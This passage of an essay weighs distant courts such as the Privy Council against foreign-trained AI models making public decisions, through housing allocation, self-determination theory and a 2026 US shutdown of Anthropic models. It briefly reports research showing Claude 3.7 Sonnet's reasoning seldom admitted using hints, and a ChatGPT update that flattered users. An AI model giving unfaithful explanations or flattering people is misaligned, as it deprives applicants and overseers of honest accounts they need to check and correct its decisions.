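Economists have looked for benefits from the Privy Council in national growth figures. A government that can pressure its courts has trouble convincing investors that it will keep its promises. Letting judges it cannot control decide final appeals should make those promises more believable, and so raise income and growth. In *Improving Credibility by Delegating Judicial Competence* (2004 working paper; journal article 2007), Voigt, Ebeling and Blume tested this on former British colonies. Some had kept the court and others had not, which they treated as a natural experiment, meaning one created by circumstances rather than by a researcher. Keeping the court was statistically significant in explaining growth.

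Statistical significance means the link is unlikely to be a coincidence, not that it is large or that the court caused it. In a good natural experiment, something close to chance decides who gets the treatment, but here governments chose whether to keep the court. Countries that kept it may have been more stable, friendlier to foreign business or less inclined to sweeping change, and any of these could have helped them grow even without the court. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but a government's general caution is hard to measure.

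Offshore finance is another possible explanation for the growth. Tax Justice Network's *British secrecy jurisdictions and the Privy Council* (2013) calls the court a "potent bedrock" for the financial industries of small, mostly British-linked territories, because wealthy owners of capital fear corruption in fully independent courts. This supports the idea that investors value a distant court, but it also suggests that some of the growth could come from people moving money there for secrecy. Either way, growth would not show that the court was good at deciding what families owe each other or how to punish murder.

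If judges vote according to their politics, they should often disagree in political cases. In another study, *Judicial Politics at the Privy Council*, Amaral-Garcia and Garoupa found that the court's judges seldom disagreed at all. Only 84 of its 828 decisions between 1998 and 2011 included a separate opinion, in which a judge dissents or agrees for different reasons. The researchers compared 341 of the decisions more closely, including all 84 with a separate opinion.

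Amaral-Garcia and Garoupa expected judges to disagree in "devolution" cases, which concerned the powers of the new governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and therefore involved Britain's own politics. Judges wrote separately in 20 of the 23 devolution cases, compared with 63 of 709 Commonwealth appeals. But 76 of the 78 separate votes in the devolution cases agreed with the result. The researchers concluded that the judges were mostly developing legal doctrine, and ruled out any major political split. They later published the work in a journal as *Judicial Behavior and Devolution at the Privy Council* (2017).

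The court also didn't simply side with governments. In a sample of Commonwealth cases, public bodies defending an earlier win lost 75 times out of 139, though the sample overrepresents divided cases.

These results fit the claim that the judges were neutral, but they can't establish it. The study measured disagreement among judges, and five people with similar careers could share a bias without disagreeing. Amaral-Garcia and Garoupa also conjecture that Commonwealth appeals interest senior British judges less, because the judges are less concerned about how the law will work in the country it applies to. If this is right, some of their apparent impartiality is indifference, which would make them poorly qualified to decide what matters to a community.

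### A minister that cannot take bribes

Albania has applied the argument from distance to AI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. The state's information technology agency had developed Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, so the system was largely foreign-trained.

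A model is appealing because it has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. But officials still write the criteria for a tender, choose which documents the model sees and control what happens to its output. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the agency that had built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspicions that they had rigged tenders. The allegations were against the two officials, not the software, but they concerned the kind of corruption that Diella was supposed to end.

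Distance protects the Privy Council from the governments whose cases it hears, because they do not appoint its judges, pay them or choose which documents they read. Diella did not get this protection from distance. Training a model abroad does not make it independent in this way if the officials it is supposed to restrain also run it.

### A worked example

Suppose a housing authority must choose between a foreign-trained model and a panel of local residents. The model gets the facts of a case right 97% of the time and applies local norms correctly 80% of the time. The panel gets the facts right 85% of the time and the norms right 95% of the time. These figures are invented, although researchers have measured real gaps between models' norms and those of the people they serve. A decision is correct only if both parts are right, and the two are independent, so the chance of a correct decision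 is the product of the two figures.

| Who decides | Facts right | Norms right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 97% | 80% | 77.6% |
| Panel | 85% | 95% | 80.75% |
| Model finds the facts, panel applies the norms | 97% | 95% | 92.15% |

The panel decides correctly slightly more often than the model, although the model is far better with facts. To match the panel, the model would need to get norms right about 83.2% of the time (the panel's overall 80.75% divided by the model's 97% on facts). Having the model find the facts and the panel judge the norms works better than either alone, if the panel can use the model's findings without getting worse at judging norms.

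Even if errors about facts and norms aren't independent, the model can at best tie with the panel. The model gets norms right in 80% of cases, so it can't get both facts and norms right more often than that. The panel gets facts wrong in 15% of cases and norms wrong in 5%, so even if those errors never occur in the same case, it gets both right 80% of the time.

The assumption that every case needs both parts matters much more. If facts alone settle some cases, the model does better, and it is right more often than the panel once fewer than about 79% of cases depend on norms. If only 30% do, the model is right in 91.2% of all cases and the panel in 83.7%. A defender of the model could fairly say that facts alone settle most housing cases. But these averages don't show who bears the mistakes. If the model's errors on norms all fall on households with dependent cousins, those households will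 lose every time, while the panel's errors may be scattered. The averages also weight all mistakes equally, so misreading a payslip counts the same as refusing to recognise someone's family.

All of these calculations depend on somebody having marked the answers. Anyone can check an income against a payslip, but marking a decision about norms requires a choice of standard. The model's 80% for norms is its rate of agreement with the community's own standard. If the supplier marked the same decisions by the standard of its home country, the norm scores could become 95% for the model and 80% for the panel. The model would then be right 92.15% of the time and the panel 68%. "Competence" at a value-laden decision therefore presupposes a standard, and a large part of the disagreement between the community and the supplier is about which standard to use.

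A defender of competence could reject both standards and judge the answers by what is actually right. Communities can be wrong about justice, as Estlund accepts, and a distant decider may sometimes judge it better, especially where a majority mistreats a minority. But people would still need a way to tell who had judged correctly.

Very skilled judges can disagree about value-laden decisions. In *Roodal*, an appeal from Trinidad and Tobago, the Privy Council held that courts could not treat death as the automatic sentence for murder. A year later, in *Matthew*, nine of its judges reconsidered the point. The country's constitution had a savings clause, which shields older laws from challenge under the bill of rights, and five of the nine held that it protected the automatic sentence. Roe and O'Kola defend that result and note that *Roodal* had departed from an earlier ruling. The four dissenters,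 whom Raznovich quotes, wrote that the majority's reading "degrades the dignity of the human person". All nine had reached the top of the same profession and were reading the same constitution, so Trinidadians could not have used a ranking by competence to decide which of them to believe.

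## The membership claim: a community should settle its own value questions

Greater judicial skill would probably not have settled *Matthew*, so somebody had to choose between the two readings of the constitution. Under the membership claim, Trinidadians should have made that choice, through their own court or some other local body, even if the majority in London chose well.

### A "foreign" voice

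Simeon McIntosh, a legal scholar from Grenada who taught at the University of the West Indies, argued persistently for this claim. From March 2009 McIntosh spent about a year touring ten countries to argue for the Caribbean Court of Justice. *The end of the Caribbean Court of Justice?* (O'Brien, 2018) quotes McIntosh's complaint that under the Privy Council "our constitutional conversation is carried out in a 'foreign' voice".

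The objection to London was more about who should interpret a community's constitution than about wrong decisions. A constitution leaves much open, so the judges who interpret it also continue to write it and help define the society it governs. McIntosh therefore rested the case for a Caribbean court on "our right of authorship of our own Fundamental Laws", as Anderson (2013) recalled in *The Funeral of the Late Simeon C. R. McIntosh*.

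Local people can also speak in a foreign voice. In *West Indian constitutional discourse*, McIntosh discusses James Tudor, a Barbadian politician who was a monarchist because Barbados had entered history as an English possession. McIntosh calls this a non sequitur, since a monarchist thinks monarchy is the best form of government, and a country's origins can't show that. Tudor was as Barbadian as anyone, which suggests that local judges could continue to speak in the same foreign voice.

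Shridath Ramphal, a former foreign minister of Guyana, told Caribbean judges in a speech that the region should leave the Privy Council to exercise its right to self-determination, not "merely because we disagree with its rulings in capital punishment cases" (Ramphal, 2009, *Caribbean judiciaries in an era of globalization*). He spent much of the speech urging Caribbean courts to take account of international law, a good deal of which other countries wrote. So Ramphal could accept norms from abroad as long as Caribbean judges applied them.

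After the Privy Council overturned a Jamaican murder ruling, Patrick Robinson wrote that Jamaica would need to replace the Privy Council even if the Council had agreed with the Jamaican judges (*The nature of reversals by a higher court*, 2024). Robinson is a Jamaican who sat on the International Court of Justice.

### The argument in premises

These writers share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

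1. Some questions have several reasonable answers.
2. A community has a right to choose among those answers.
3. An outsider who chooses instead takes that choice away, even by choosing well.

It follows that an outsider has no right to decide such questions unless the community has given it one.

Good judges disagree, which is some evidence for the first premise. Robinson's research, presented in 2010, found that London's judges allowed between 30 and 40 per cent of appeals from Jamaica's Court of Appeal and about the same share from Britain's, yet nobody in Britain concludes that its appeal judges are incompetent. Robinson says a reversal only means that three or five people took a different approach. But judges may also disagree because a question is hard, even though it has one right answer. The ruling about a juror who had tried to bribe the others prompted Robinson's article. Many people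 would say that a trial with such a juror is unfair anywhere. If they are right, Jamaica had no special choice to make. The premise is more convincing when the question is whether a cousin is a dependant.

Colonial rule is a good test of the other two premises because nearly everyone now agrees that it was right to end it, while philosophers still disagree about why. Colonial rule involved massacre, forced labour and theft, and a company selling a ranking model does none of these. The philosophers Anna Stilz and Lea Ypi are useful here because they ask what would be wrong with even a benign colonial government. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* distinguishes this question from the question of what was most fundamentally wrong with colonialism.

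Stilz (2015) argues in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* that people can object to colonial rule even when it protects their basic rights. They are "takers" of their institutions, who want to be well served, but they are also "makers", who want to create those institutions together. Unjust treatment is enough to explain why the Congo had a claim to independence from King Leopold of Belgium, whose officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. But reformers later tried to build empires that treated people justly. From 1919 the League of Nations required colonial powers to report each year on how they governed certain territories. Stilz thinks the people living there would still have had an objection, because they had no part in creating the institutions that governed them.

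The vote alone doesn't satisfy this second interest. Stilz imagines that France overthrew Libya's ruler in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same political rights as everyone else in France. A referendum across both countries could have approved the annexation, since the French would far outnumber the Libyans. Each Libyan would have an equal vote, but Libya would never have had a say of its own. Similarly, Ireland elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922 and still wanted to leave.

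Stilz concludes that a state's rule is legitimate if it protects basic rights and if the people under it generally affirm their part in it. Rule that began by force can still meet these conditions. American planters overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but Hawaii's voters later backed statehood by a huge majority, and Stilz thinks this removed the case for restoring independence.

On Stilz's theory, a decider's right to decide depends partly on acceptance, which is awkward for McIntosh. Voters in Grenada and in Antigua and Barbuda rejected the Caribbean court in 2018. If they were affirming the Privy Council, Stilz's theory gives nobody a reason to overrule them. Robinson attributes Jamaicans' faith in London to slavery and colonisation, which taught people to see foreign institutions as superior to their own. *‘HOGWASH!’* (Francis, 2024) reports a similar protest from the Barbadian lawyer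 Larry Smith, who asked whether Caribbean people were saying that they "cannot stand in judgment of ourselves". Robinson and Smith may be right about the cause, but anyone who defends a community's right to choose has to respect its choice even when it favours London.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because of the relationship it creates between ruler and ruled, a political association that denies some members equal and reciprocal terms. The terms can be unequal because of how the rules were made or what they contain, so a power that imposed excellent rules would still do wrong by imposing them. Ypi compares colonial rule to a forced marriage, which is still wrong even if the spouse turns out to be kind. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (van Wietmarschen 2018) reports Laura Valentini's objection that Ypi's account is ambiguous. "Equal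 terms" could mean equality between persons or between peoples, and annexed Libya would have equality between persons but not between peoples.

### A model that is never wrong

Suppose the housing authority's foreign-trained model correctly predicts, for every household, the decision that a panel of residents would have reached after a full hearing. Would the residents lose anything by letting it decide?

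The answer depends on why membership was supposed to matter, and people often give several reasons at once. In *The Caribbean Court of Justice*, Vasciannie objects that the Privy Council's judges have had little exposure to Caribbean social and economic life, and also argues that having one's own judges is a main attribute of sovereignty.

In one version of the membership claim, members should decide because they know local norms better. This is the competence defence with members as the experts, so it fails against the perfect model, which would know those norms better than they do.

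A different reason for letting members decide is that they have to live with the results, whereas a judge in London does not. If the fear is that outsiders will be careless with other people's lives, the model addresses it, since every family gets what the panel would have given it. Perhaps living with the results entitles people to a say whatever the outcome. That argument holds even if the model is perfect, but it gives a say to people because they are affected, not because they are members. The ranking matters enormously to a migrant family on the list and hardly at all to a wealthy citizen who will never apply for housing. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, examines the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it.

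According to the remaining version of the claim, it matters in itself that members make the decision. Even if a pollster had called every election correctly for a century, few people would cancel the next election and swear in the predicted winner, because voting is something citizens do together as well as a way to find out what they want. Residents govern themselves when they argue about cousins, listen to the applicant and take responsibility for turning somebody away, but not when a machine merely works out what they would have said. Raz's independence condition makes a similar point about individuals, and Stilz's idea of "makers" extends it to groups.

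Ending the panel's meetings would also have a practical drawback. People change their minds by arguing, and the panel's members would no longer argue with each other. After twenty years, the model would be predicting the verdicts the panel would have reached if it had kept meeting, and nobody could check whether it was still right.

The thought experiment also leaves out the choice of whose verdict counts as the community's, which somebody must make before the model can predict anything. It could be the verdict of most adults, a panel chosen by lot, the elders or the local courts. If these disagree about the cousin, the authority could predict each verdict perfectly and still not know which to follow. That choice is itself value-laden, so on the membership claim it belongs to the members.

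This claim does not require residents to read thousands of housing files, since Stilz does not require citizens to intend every policy of their state. A town that knowingly adopted the perfect model for its housing list, and could drop it again, would still be making its own institutions. McIntosh's view of interpretation is harder to reconcile with this. If judges partly write the rules they apply, then a model that settles every unusual case about aunts and cousins is gradually writing the town's definition of a family. The town could decide the precedent-setting cases itself and leave the rest to the model, but someone would have to recognize which cases set precedents.

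### Who belongs, and whom they may appoint

The claim that a community should decide depends on knowing who belongs to it. The philosopher David Miller argues that theories like Stilz's cannot explain self-determination without implicitly relying on the political identities they claim not to need. Caribbean supporters of the claim disagree about which community should decide. Ramphal says "West Indians are one people", while Jamaica's justice minister wants a Jamaican court. Some members of these communities reject the claim altogether. The Barbados Advocate's *Exercises in sovereignty, self-doubt or apathy?* quotes a minority of Trinidad and Tobago's Constitution Commission who in 1974 wanted the appeal to London "most jealously guarded".

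This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between a regional court and a national one. It is less serious for the housing authority, because a software company in California is an outsider under any of these definitions. But it becomes serious again once the authority asks the company to build in "the community's" norms.

Another objection is that local decision-makers can be remote from most of the people they judge. Thomas (2022) notes in *Should the Commonwealth Caribbean Abolish Appeals to the Privy Council?* that Caribbean judges and politicians generally come from the same small elites, and that many judges are former politicians. An applicant sharing two rooms with three relatives may have little more in common with a judge from the capital than with one from London. New Zealand's settler judges were also local, and they denied that Māori had title to their land.

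A defender of membership can reply that belonging is necessary but not sufficient for a right to decide. Stilz's theory allows a stronger reply, because it gives a claim to any group that remains alienated from the institutions that govern it, including indigenous peoples inside independent states. On that view, Māori could have made the same complaint against Wellington that Wellington's judges made against London, so the membership claim can also be used against some of the local elites who most favour it.

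Some communities choose outsiders as judges. In *Foreign Judges in the Pacific* (2021), the legal scholar Anna Dziedzic studied nine island states, including Fiji, Samoa and Tonga, and found that over three-quarters of their judges were foreign. These judges sit on the countries' own courts and hear constitutional cases. Dziedzic argues that their connection to the state and its people is weak, and that people have come to see them as representatives of an international profession.

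Appointing a foreign judge is better understood as one way for a community to use its right to decide. If only members could ever have that right, these states would be wronging themselves by their own appointments. Counsel's *Privy Council colonialism piercing the constitutional veil* accepts that Caribbean people may keep the Privy Council but finds this hard to reconcile with a right to self-determination that nobody can give away. However, a state that appoints a judge for a few years has not given the right away, provided it can take the power back. Jamaica had trouble taking it back. When its government tried to end appeals by an ordinary parliamentary majority, the Privy Council ruled the attempt unconstitutional, as O'Brien recounts. The ruling may have been correct, but Jamaica had to argue its case before the court it was trying to leave.

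### AI without a community

A housing authority that buys a foreign-trained model looks more like a Pacific state hiring a judge than a colony. But Ypi's account also covers commercial colonialism, which often began with agreements. The British East India Company set up trading posts with the consent of Indian authorities and worked alongside them for two centuries. Ypi draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that settlers could acquire land by contract only if the contract did not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. An authority that can't find out whose judgements shaped a model is in a poor position to consent to them, and its applicants may not know that it uses a model.

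Abiri argues that the private "constitutions" companies write for their models lack a credible link to an identifiable political community, and that better procedures cannot supply one. The example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasons. These procedures may improve how Meta uses its power, but they do not justify Meta having it. Abiri would place the rule-making in institutions that the public already treats as authoritative, so that people will accept the rules. McIntosh would want this for a different reason, which is that people have a right to write the rules themselves.

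Critics of AI have explicitly compared it to colonialism. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that colonial patterns of power have outlasted the colonies and now shape AI. They pointed to poorly paid data labelling in poorer countries and to companies that test systems abroad, where people have less protection. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (2023), Muldoon and Wu added that describing AI as universal and objective hides the exploitation of workers and knowledge behind it.

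Only some of this supports the membership claim. Underpaying data workers is just as wrong when a local firm does it. The point about objectivity is closer to McIntosh's argument, and perhaps more pressing for AI than it was for the court. Everyone knew that the Privy Council was British, but an applicant who sees a score on a screen has no particular reason to ask whose idea of a family it reflects.

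A local supplier would address some of these complaints, even if its model followed local norms no better, but the model would still not be a member of the community. In Stilz's account, citizens sustain their state by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and voting, and they understand that they are doing this together. A locally built model does none of these things, and it will never need housing itself or meet rejected applicants in daily life.

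A model could still be local in the way a statute is, if local people wrote it and can rewrite it. Even a foreign model might become local with time. McIntosh's *Making Our Constitutions Our Own* quotes Hugh Springer, a governor-general of Barbados, as saying that the constitution came from Britain but "a dozen generations of Barbadians have made it their own". A town would have much less time to do that with a model that its supplier replaces every year.

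## The accountability claim: a decider must answer to those it decides for

A town that can drop a foreign model, or rewrite its instructions, has some control over it even though the model will never belong to the town. Under the accountability claim, a decider's right to decide comes from this control by the people it decides for, so its origin matters only if distance makes it harder to control.

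Whether a judge belongs to a community is separate from whether the judge is accountable to it. Syed Ameer Ali became the first South Asian judge on the Privy Council in 1909, and Dinshaw Mulla joined in 1930. Ibhawoh credits both with bringing indigenous perspectives to cases on Hindu and Islamic law. They were Indians deciding Indian appeals, but Britain had appointed them and Indians could not remove them. By contrast, a Pacific state that hires an Australian judge for three years has an outsider on its bench, but can decline to renew the contract. Local rulers can also be unaccountable, as were the soldiers who seized power in the Gambia in 1994.

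### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why control might matter even when a decider behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he calls power arbitrary when its holder can interfere in people's lives at will, without having to take account of their interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century minister Joseph Priestley, who argued that if the British Parliament could tax the American colonists one penny, it could also take their last.

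Residents could make the same complaint about a model that ranked every household correctly. If nothing obliges the supplier to keep the rankings correct, residents are relying on its goodwill. The supplier may have to please the housing authority to keep its business, but the applicant with the unemployed cousin isn't a paying customer and has no business to withdraw.

Another philosopher, Seth Lazar, calls automated systems "authorities" when they help determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. According to Abiri, Lazar argues that whoever designs or deploys such a system owes the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether it governs them legitimately. Telling the applicant why she came 312th on the list would not meet this standard unless she could also find out who decided that cousins don't count and what right they had to decide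 it.

Accountability can be broken down into five powers:

1. to know the reasons for a decision
2. to challenge it before someone who can change it
3. to override it, by reversing the decision or changing the rule behind it
4. to choose the decider
5. to leave, by ending the decider's authority

The powers to know the reasons for a decision and to challenge it matter most to the applicant, who can't go to another housing authority. The other powers usually belong to the community, which acts through a council or a parliament.

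### Knowing the reasons

For most of its history, the Privy Council explained its decisions at length but hid any disagreement among its judges. Ibhawoh writes that the judges published a detailed judgment alongside their short report to the Crown. Until 1966 they published no dissents and presented every judgment as unanimous. One justification was that the sovereign should not be troubled with conflicting advice, and another was the court's prestige. When proposals were made in 1901 to publish dissents, the Lord Chancellor worried that Indian lawyers would scrutinize them and that the court would lose standing in the colonies.

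A losing party could therefore read why it had lost, but could not tell whether any of the judges had agreed with it. Between the wars, Canadians heard rumours that the judges were divided, which nobody could confirm. When a dissent is published, critics can use an argument that a senior judge has already worked out, and legislators can see that the law could reasonably have gone the other way. Trinidadians had this help in *Matthew*, where four judges explained why they thought the majority was wrong.

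A language model will give reasons for any ranking, and they usually sound sensible. But it generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested this by adding hints to test questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an applicant reading a fluent paragraph about her grandmother's good health can't tell whether it describes how the model produced the ranking.

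Judges, like models, don't always reveal their real reasons. But a judge who writes that cousins count only where there is a legal duty to support them makes it awkward to decide the next cousin's case differently, whereas a model's explanation of one file doesn't make it any harder for the model to treat the next file differently.

Where explaining every output is impractical, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles that describe what the system is meant to do, and sending short, plain letters about decisions with serious consequences. If the authority published its rule on cousins, an applicant could check her result against it without knowing how the model works. That would not help the applicant whose cousin minds the child, because nobody wrote a rule for her situation.

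### Challenging the decision

A decider's reasons are of limited use to someone who can't afford to contest them. Cost and distance kept most colonial subjects from taking a case to London. According to the Jamaica Observer, Jamaica's opposition leader, Mark Golding, told a party meeting in July 2025 that an appellant still has to be "a multi-millionaire" and needs a UK visa, which Britain may refuse.

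Golding was campaigning, and the court has defenders. The barrister writing in Counsel points out that the court was already doing much of its work remotely in 2021, and its website has recordings of hearings from Mauritius. The barrister also argues that London barristers have low overheads and need not cost more than senior local ones. Remote hearings deal with most of the visa problem, but litigants still have to pay their lawyers.

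Having a human official review only appeals from a model's decisions can take far less time than having one review every file. Suppose 5,000 households apply, a tenth of them appeal, and an official spends twenty minutes on each appeal. The appeals would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person, whereas giving every file the same attention would take most of a year.

But the official has to look at the household afresh, because an official who sees only the model's score and explanation is mostly checking whether the explanation reads well. Abiri cites work by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on how automation at American agencies can leave courts with little record to review. Appeals also help only people who suspect a mistake. For example, an applicant who assumes that cousins never count won't challenge a ranking that ignored her cousins.

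### Official rules in India and Canada

Some courts and governments in former colonies now insist that a human remain responsible. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a policy on AI for the state's district courts. It forbids using AI tools to reach findings or judgments, because the judge is responsible for the judgment. Courts may use approved tools for lesser tasks, but must check the results and record each use. The ban covers Indian systems as well as foreign ones and makes no exception for more accurate models, so it fits the accountability claim better than the competence defence.

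Canada allows more under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and was revised in 2025. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in federal departments. Departments must assess a system's likely impact, tell people it is being used, and explain its decisions and how to contest them. For decisions with the highest impact, a human must have the final say. Departments that use proprietary software must also keep the right to test it.

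A foreign-trained model could meet all of Canada's conditions. Neither rule, however, can guarantee that the responsible human does more than sign.

### Overriding the decision and the rule

After a Privy Council ruling in London, a local legislature could sometimes change the law for later cases, as India's did in 1913 after rulings on Muslim endowments. Constitutional rulings were harder to undo. After the Privy Council struck down Canada's unemployment insurance law in 1937, Canada needed a constitutional amendment to restore the scheme. Only the British Parliament could pass one at the time, and it did so in 1940. The Privy Council's later ruling on marriage in Bermuda did not create this difficulty, because it left the question to Bermuda's own legislature.

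A housing authority seems better placed than any parliament to correct the model's decisions, since it can move a family up the list and add a sentence about cousins to the model's instructions within a day.

The supplier can change how cases are decided just as quickly, though. When it replaces a model with a newer version, the authority's instructions stay the same, but the new model may fill the gaps in them differently. Two households with identical facts could get different decisions because one applied in May and the other in July. Abiri, summarising Calo and Citron, calls this "rulemaking by model iteration rather than public comment".

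Suppliers don't always foresee the effects of their updates. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and withdrew the update within days. People noticed the flattery because it was so obvious, but a slight change in how much a cousin counts would be much harder to spot. To check for one, the authority could run a few hundred old files through each new version and count how many households change places. If it disliked the result, it would need better instructions, or a contract that let it keep the old version for a while.

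### Choosing the decider

Caribbean states have no say in appointing the London judges who hear their appeals, a complaint that Counsel's barrister acknowledges while defending the court. A housing authority, by contrast, chooses its AI supplier. It can ask to be told before the model version changes, to run its own tests, and to see the supplier's standing instructions to the model. AI is hard to scrutinise partly because the mathematics is difficult, but also because companies treat data and prompts as trade secrets, and a buyer can refuse to buy on those terms.

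How much a buyer can demand depends on its size and its alternatives. A town of 40,000 people will probably get the standard contract. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that most countries depend on some part of American technology, while others prefer Chinese open-source models. A choice between two foreign suppliers can satisfy the accountability claim if both would accept real conditions, but it does little to satisfy the membership claim.

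The applicant can influence this choice only as a voter, and most voters are not waiting for a home. If she is a recent migrant, she may not be able to vote. An authority could fully control its model and still leave her with very little say, so she needs to be given reasons for the decision in her case and a way to appeal it.

### Leaving, and being cut off

Many former colonies used their power to leave distant appeal courts, though some waited decades. An authority can likewise leave its AI supplier when the contract ends, provided that somebody still knows how to do the work. After ten years, the clerks who used to make these decisions may have retired. The supplier or its government may also end the arrangement first.

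On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released a model called Fable 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

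The two sides gave different accounts of why the US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no specifics. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis.

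Users abroad lost both models for nearly three weeks. Chatham House reports that the EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. On 26 June the US government allowed a select group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July.

The practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so a housing authority using an older, cheaper model would have noticed nothing. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct impact in India at first. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) claims that the order shut down projects worldwide, but offers little support beyond a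 post by a British MP, who wrote that hospitals had been piloting the model.

Governments were alarmed that the shutdown could happen again, to something they relied on. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the London law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote for its clients, warns that users outside the United States can lose a model at a few hours' notice, and that most AI contracts allow suspension for regulatory reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries to "build out and diversify". Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reports that Indians debated a fund of $5 billion a year for their own AI. A Dutch member of the European Parliament spoke of "digital colonization".

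Their worry continued after the ban was lifted. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls reserved a right to reimpose them but set no criteria for doing so. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that nobody outside the government could tell whether the framework barred sharing them with foreign governments.

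Fable also came back slightly changed. According to RANE (2026), an older model would now handle some routine tasks, including coding, in its place. Bove (2026) reported that the commerce secretary said officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. There is no sign that anyone altered its views on families or other contested values. But if they had, foreign customers would have had no part in the talks and no record of them.

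The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly an override by Congress whenever the US government restricts a model. These reforms would make the government answer to Americans, but a housing authority in Kingston or Nairobi would still depend on officials who don't answer to Jamaicans or Kenyans.

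The authority's best protection is to have an alternative ready. It could, for example, run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. A foreign government couldn't switch that copy off remotely, nor could a supplier update it without permission. The authority would need people who can run it. The model might be weaker than the best ones on sale, but ranking households probably doesn't require the best.

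### Should judges answer to the public?

Many people would say that a good judge should not answer to the public at all. Checking opinion polls before sentencing, or fearing a call from a minister, makes a judge worse. The Privy Council's defenders value it because no Caribbean government can pressure it, and an applicant might likewise prefer a model that no councillor can influence.

But a community can control the rules and the appointments without controlling individual cases. A parliament that passes a sentencing law affects thousands of decisions without telling any judge how to decide a particular case. On Pettit's definition, the judge's power need not be arbitrary, because the judge works under law that other people made and can change. Golding wants Jamaica to replace the Privy Council with the Caribbean Court of Justice, and praises that court because a regional commission appoints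 its judges and politicians cannot interfere.

Britain has independent judges and also controls the process that appoints them, and Jamaica could reasonably want both. The need for independence therefore doesn't justify giving Caribbean states no say in which judges sit in London.

The distinction between rules and cases is harder to keep in practice. Suppose a councillor's nephew narrowly misses a flat, and a week later the council lets applicants count friends who lodge with them, as the nephew's friends do. The council has changed only a general rule, which is its job, but it has also fixed the result in his favour. It could guard against this by changing definitions only before a list opens, applying them to everyone and recording who asked for the change. The same restrictions would suit the model. Officials should be able to rewrite its published instructions for next year's list, but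 not to secretly add a note to one family's file.

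## Whether a distant court understood local norms: the Muslim endowment rulings

India's legislature changed its law on Muslim endowments in 1913 because Indian Muslims were convinced that the Privy Council had got their law wrong. The dispute is a hard test for the competence defence because the judges in London reached a result that most Muslim jurists would have rejected, even though they were trying to apply Muslim law and had some of the best authorities on it in front of them.

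### What a family waqf is

A waqf, which British lawyers usually spelled "wakf", is an endowment under Islamic law. The owner permanently gives up land or another lasting asset, and a manager pays its income to whomever the founder has named. Many endowments support mosques, schools or the poor. In a family waqf, the income goes to the founder's children and their descendants until the line dies out, then to the poor. The founder in the Calcutta case *Bikani Mia*, whose deed appears on Legitquest, named two sons, four daughters and a wife, then the children's descendants, and finally the poor. He wanted to keep family quarrels from damaging the property.

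Muslim owners had few other ways to provide for later generations. The Council of the Governor General of India's *Abstract of the Proceedings* (1911) records how Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the Bombay lawyer who later founded Pakistan, explained the difficulty to fellow legislators. A gift had to be immediate and outright, so a father could not give a house to his daughter for life and then to her children. A will could dispose of only a third of his estate, and could not favour one heir unless the others agreed. A family waqf avoided these limits on gifts and wills.

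It also counted as charity. Syed Ameer Ali, a judge in Calcutta and the author of a standard work on Muslim law, cited a saying of the Prophet that keeping one's family from want is "more pious than giving alms to beggars".

### The sons who wanted the land back

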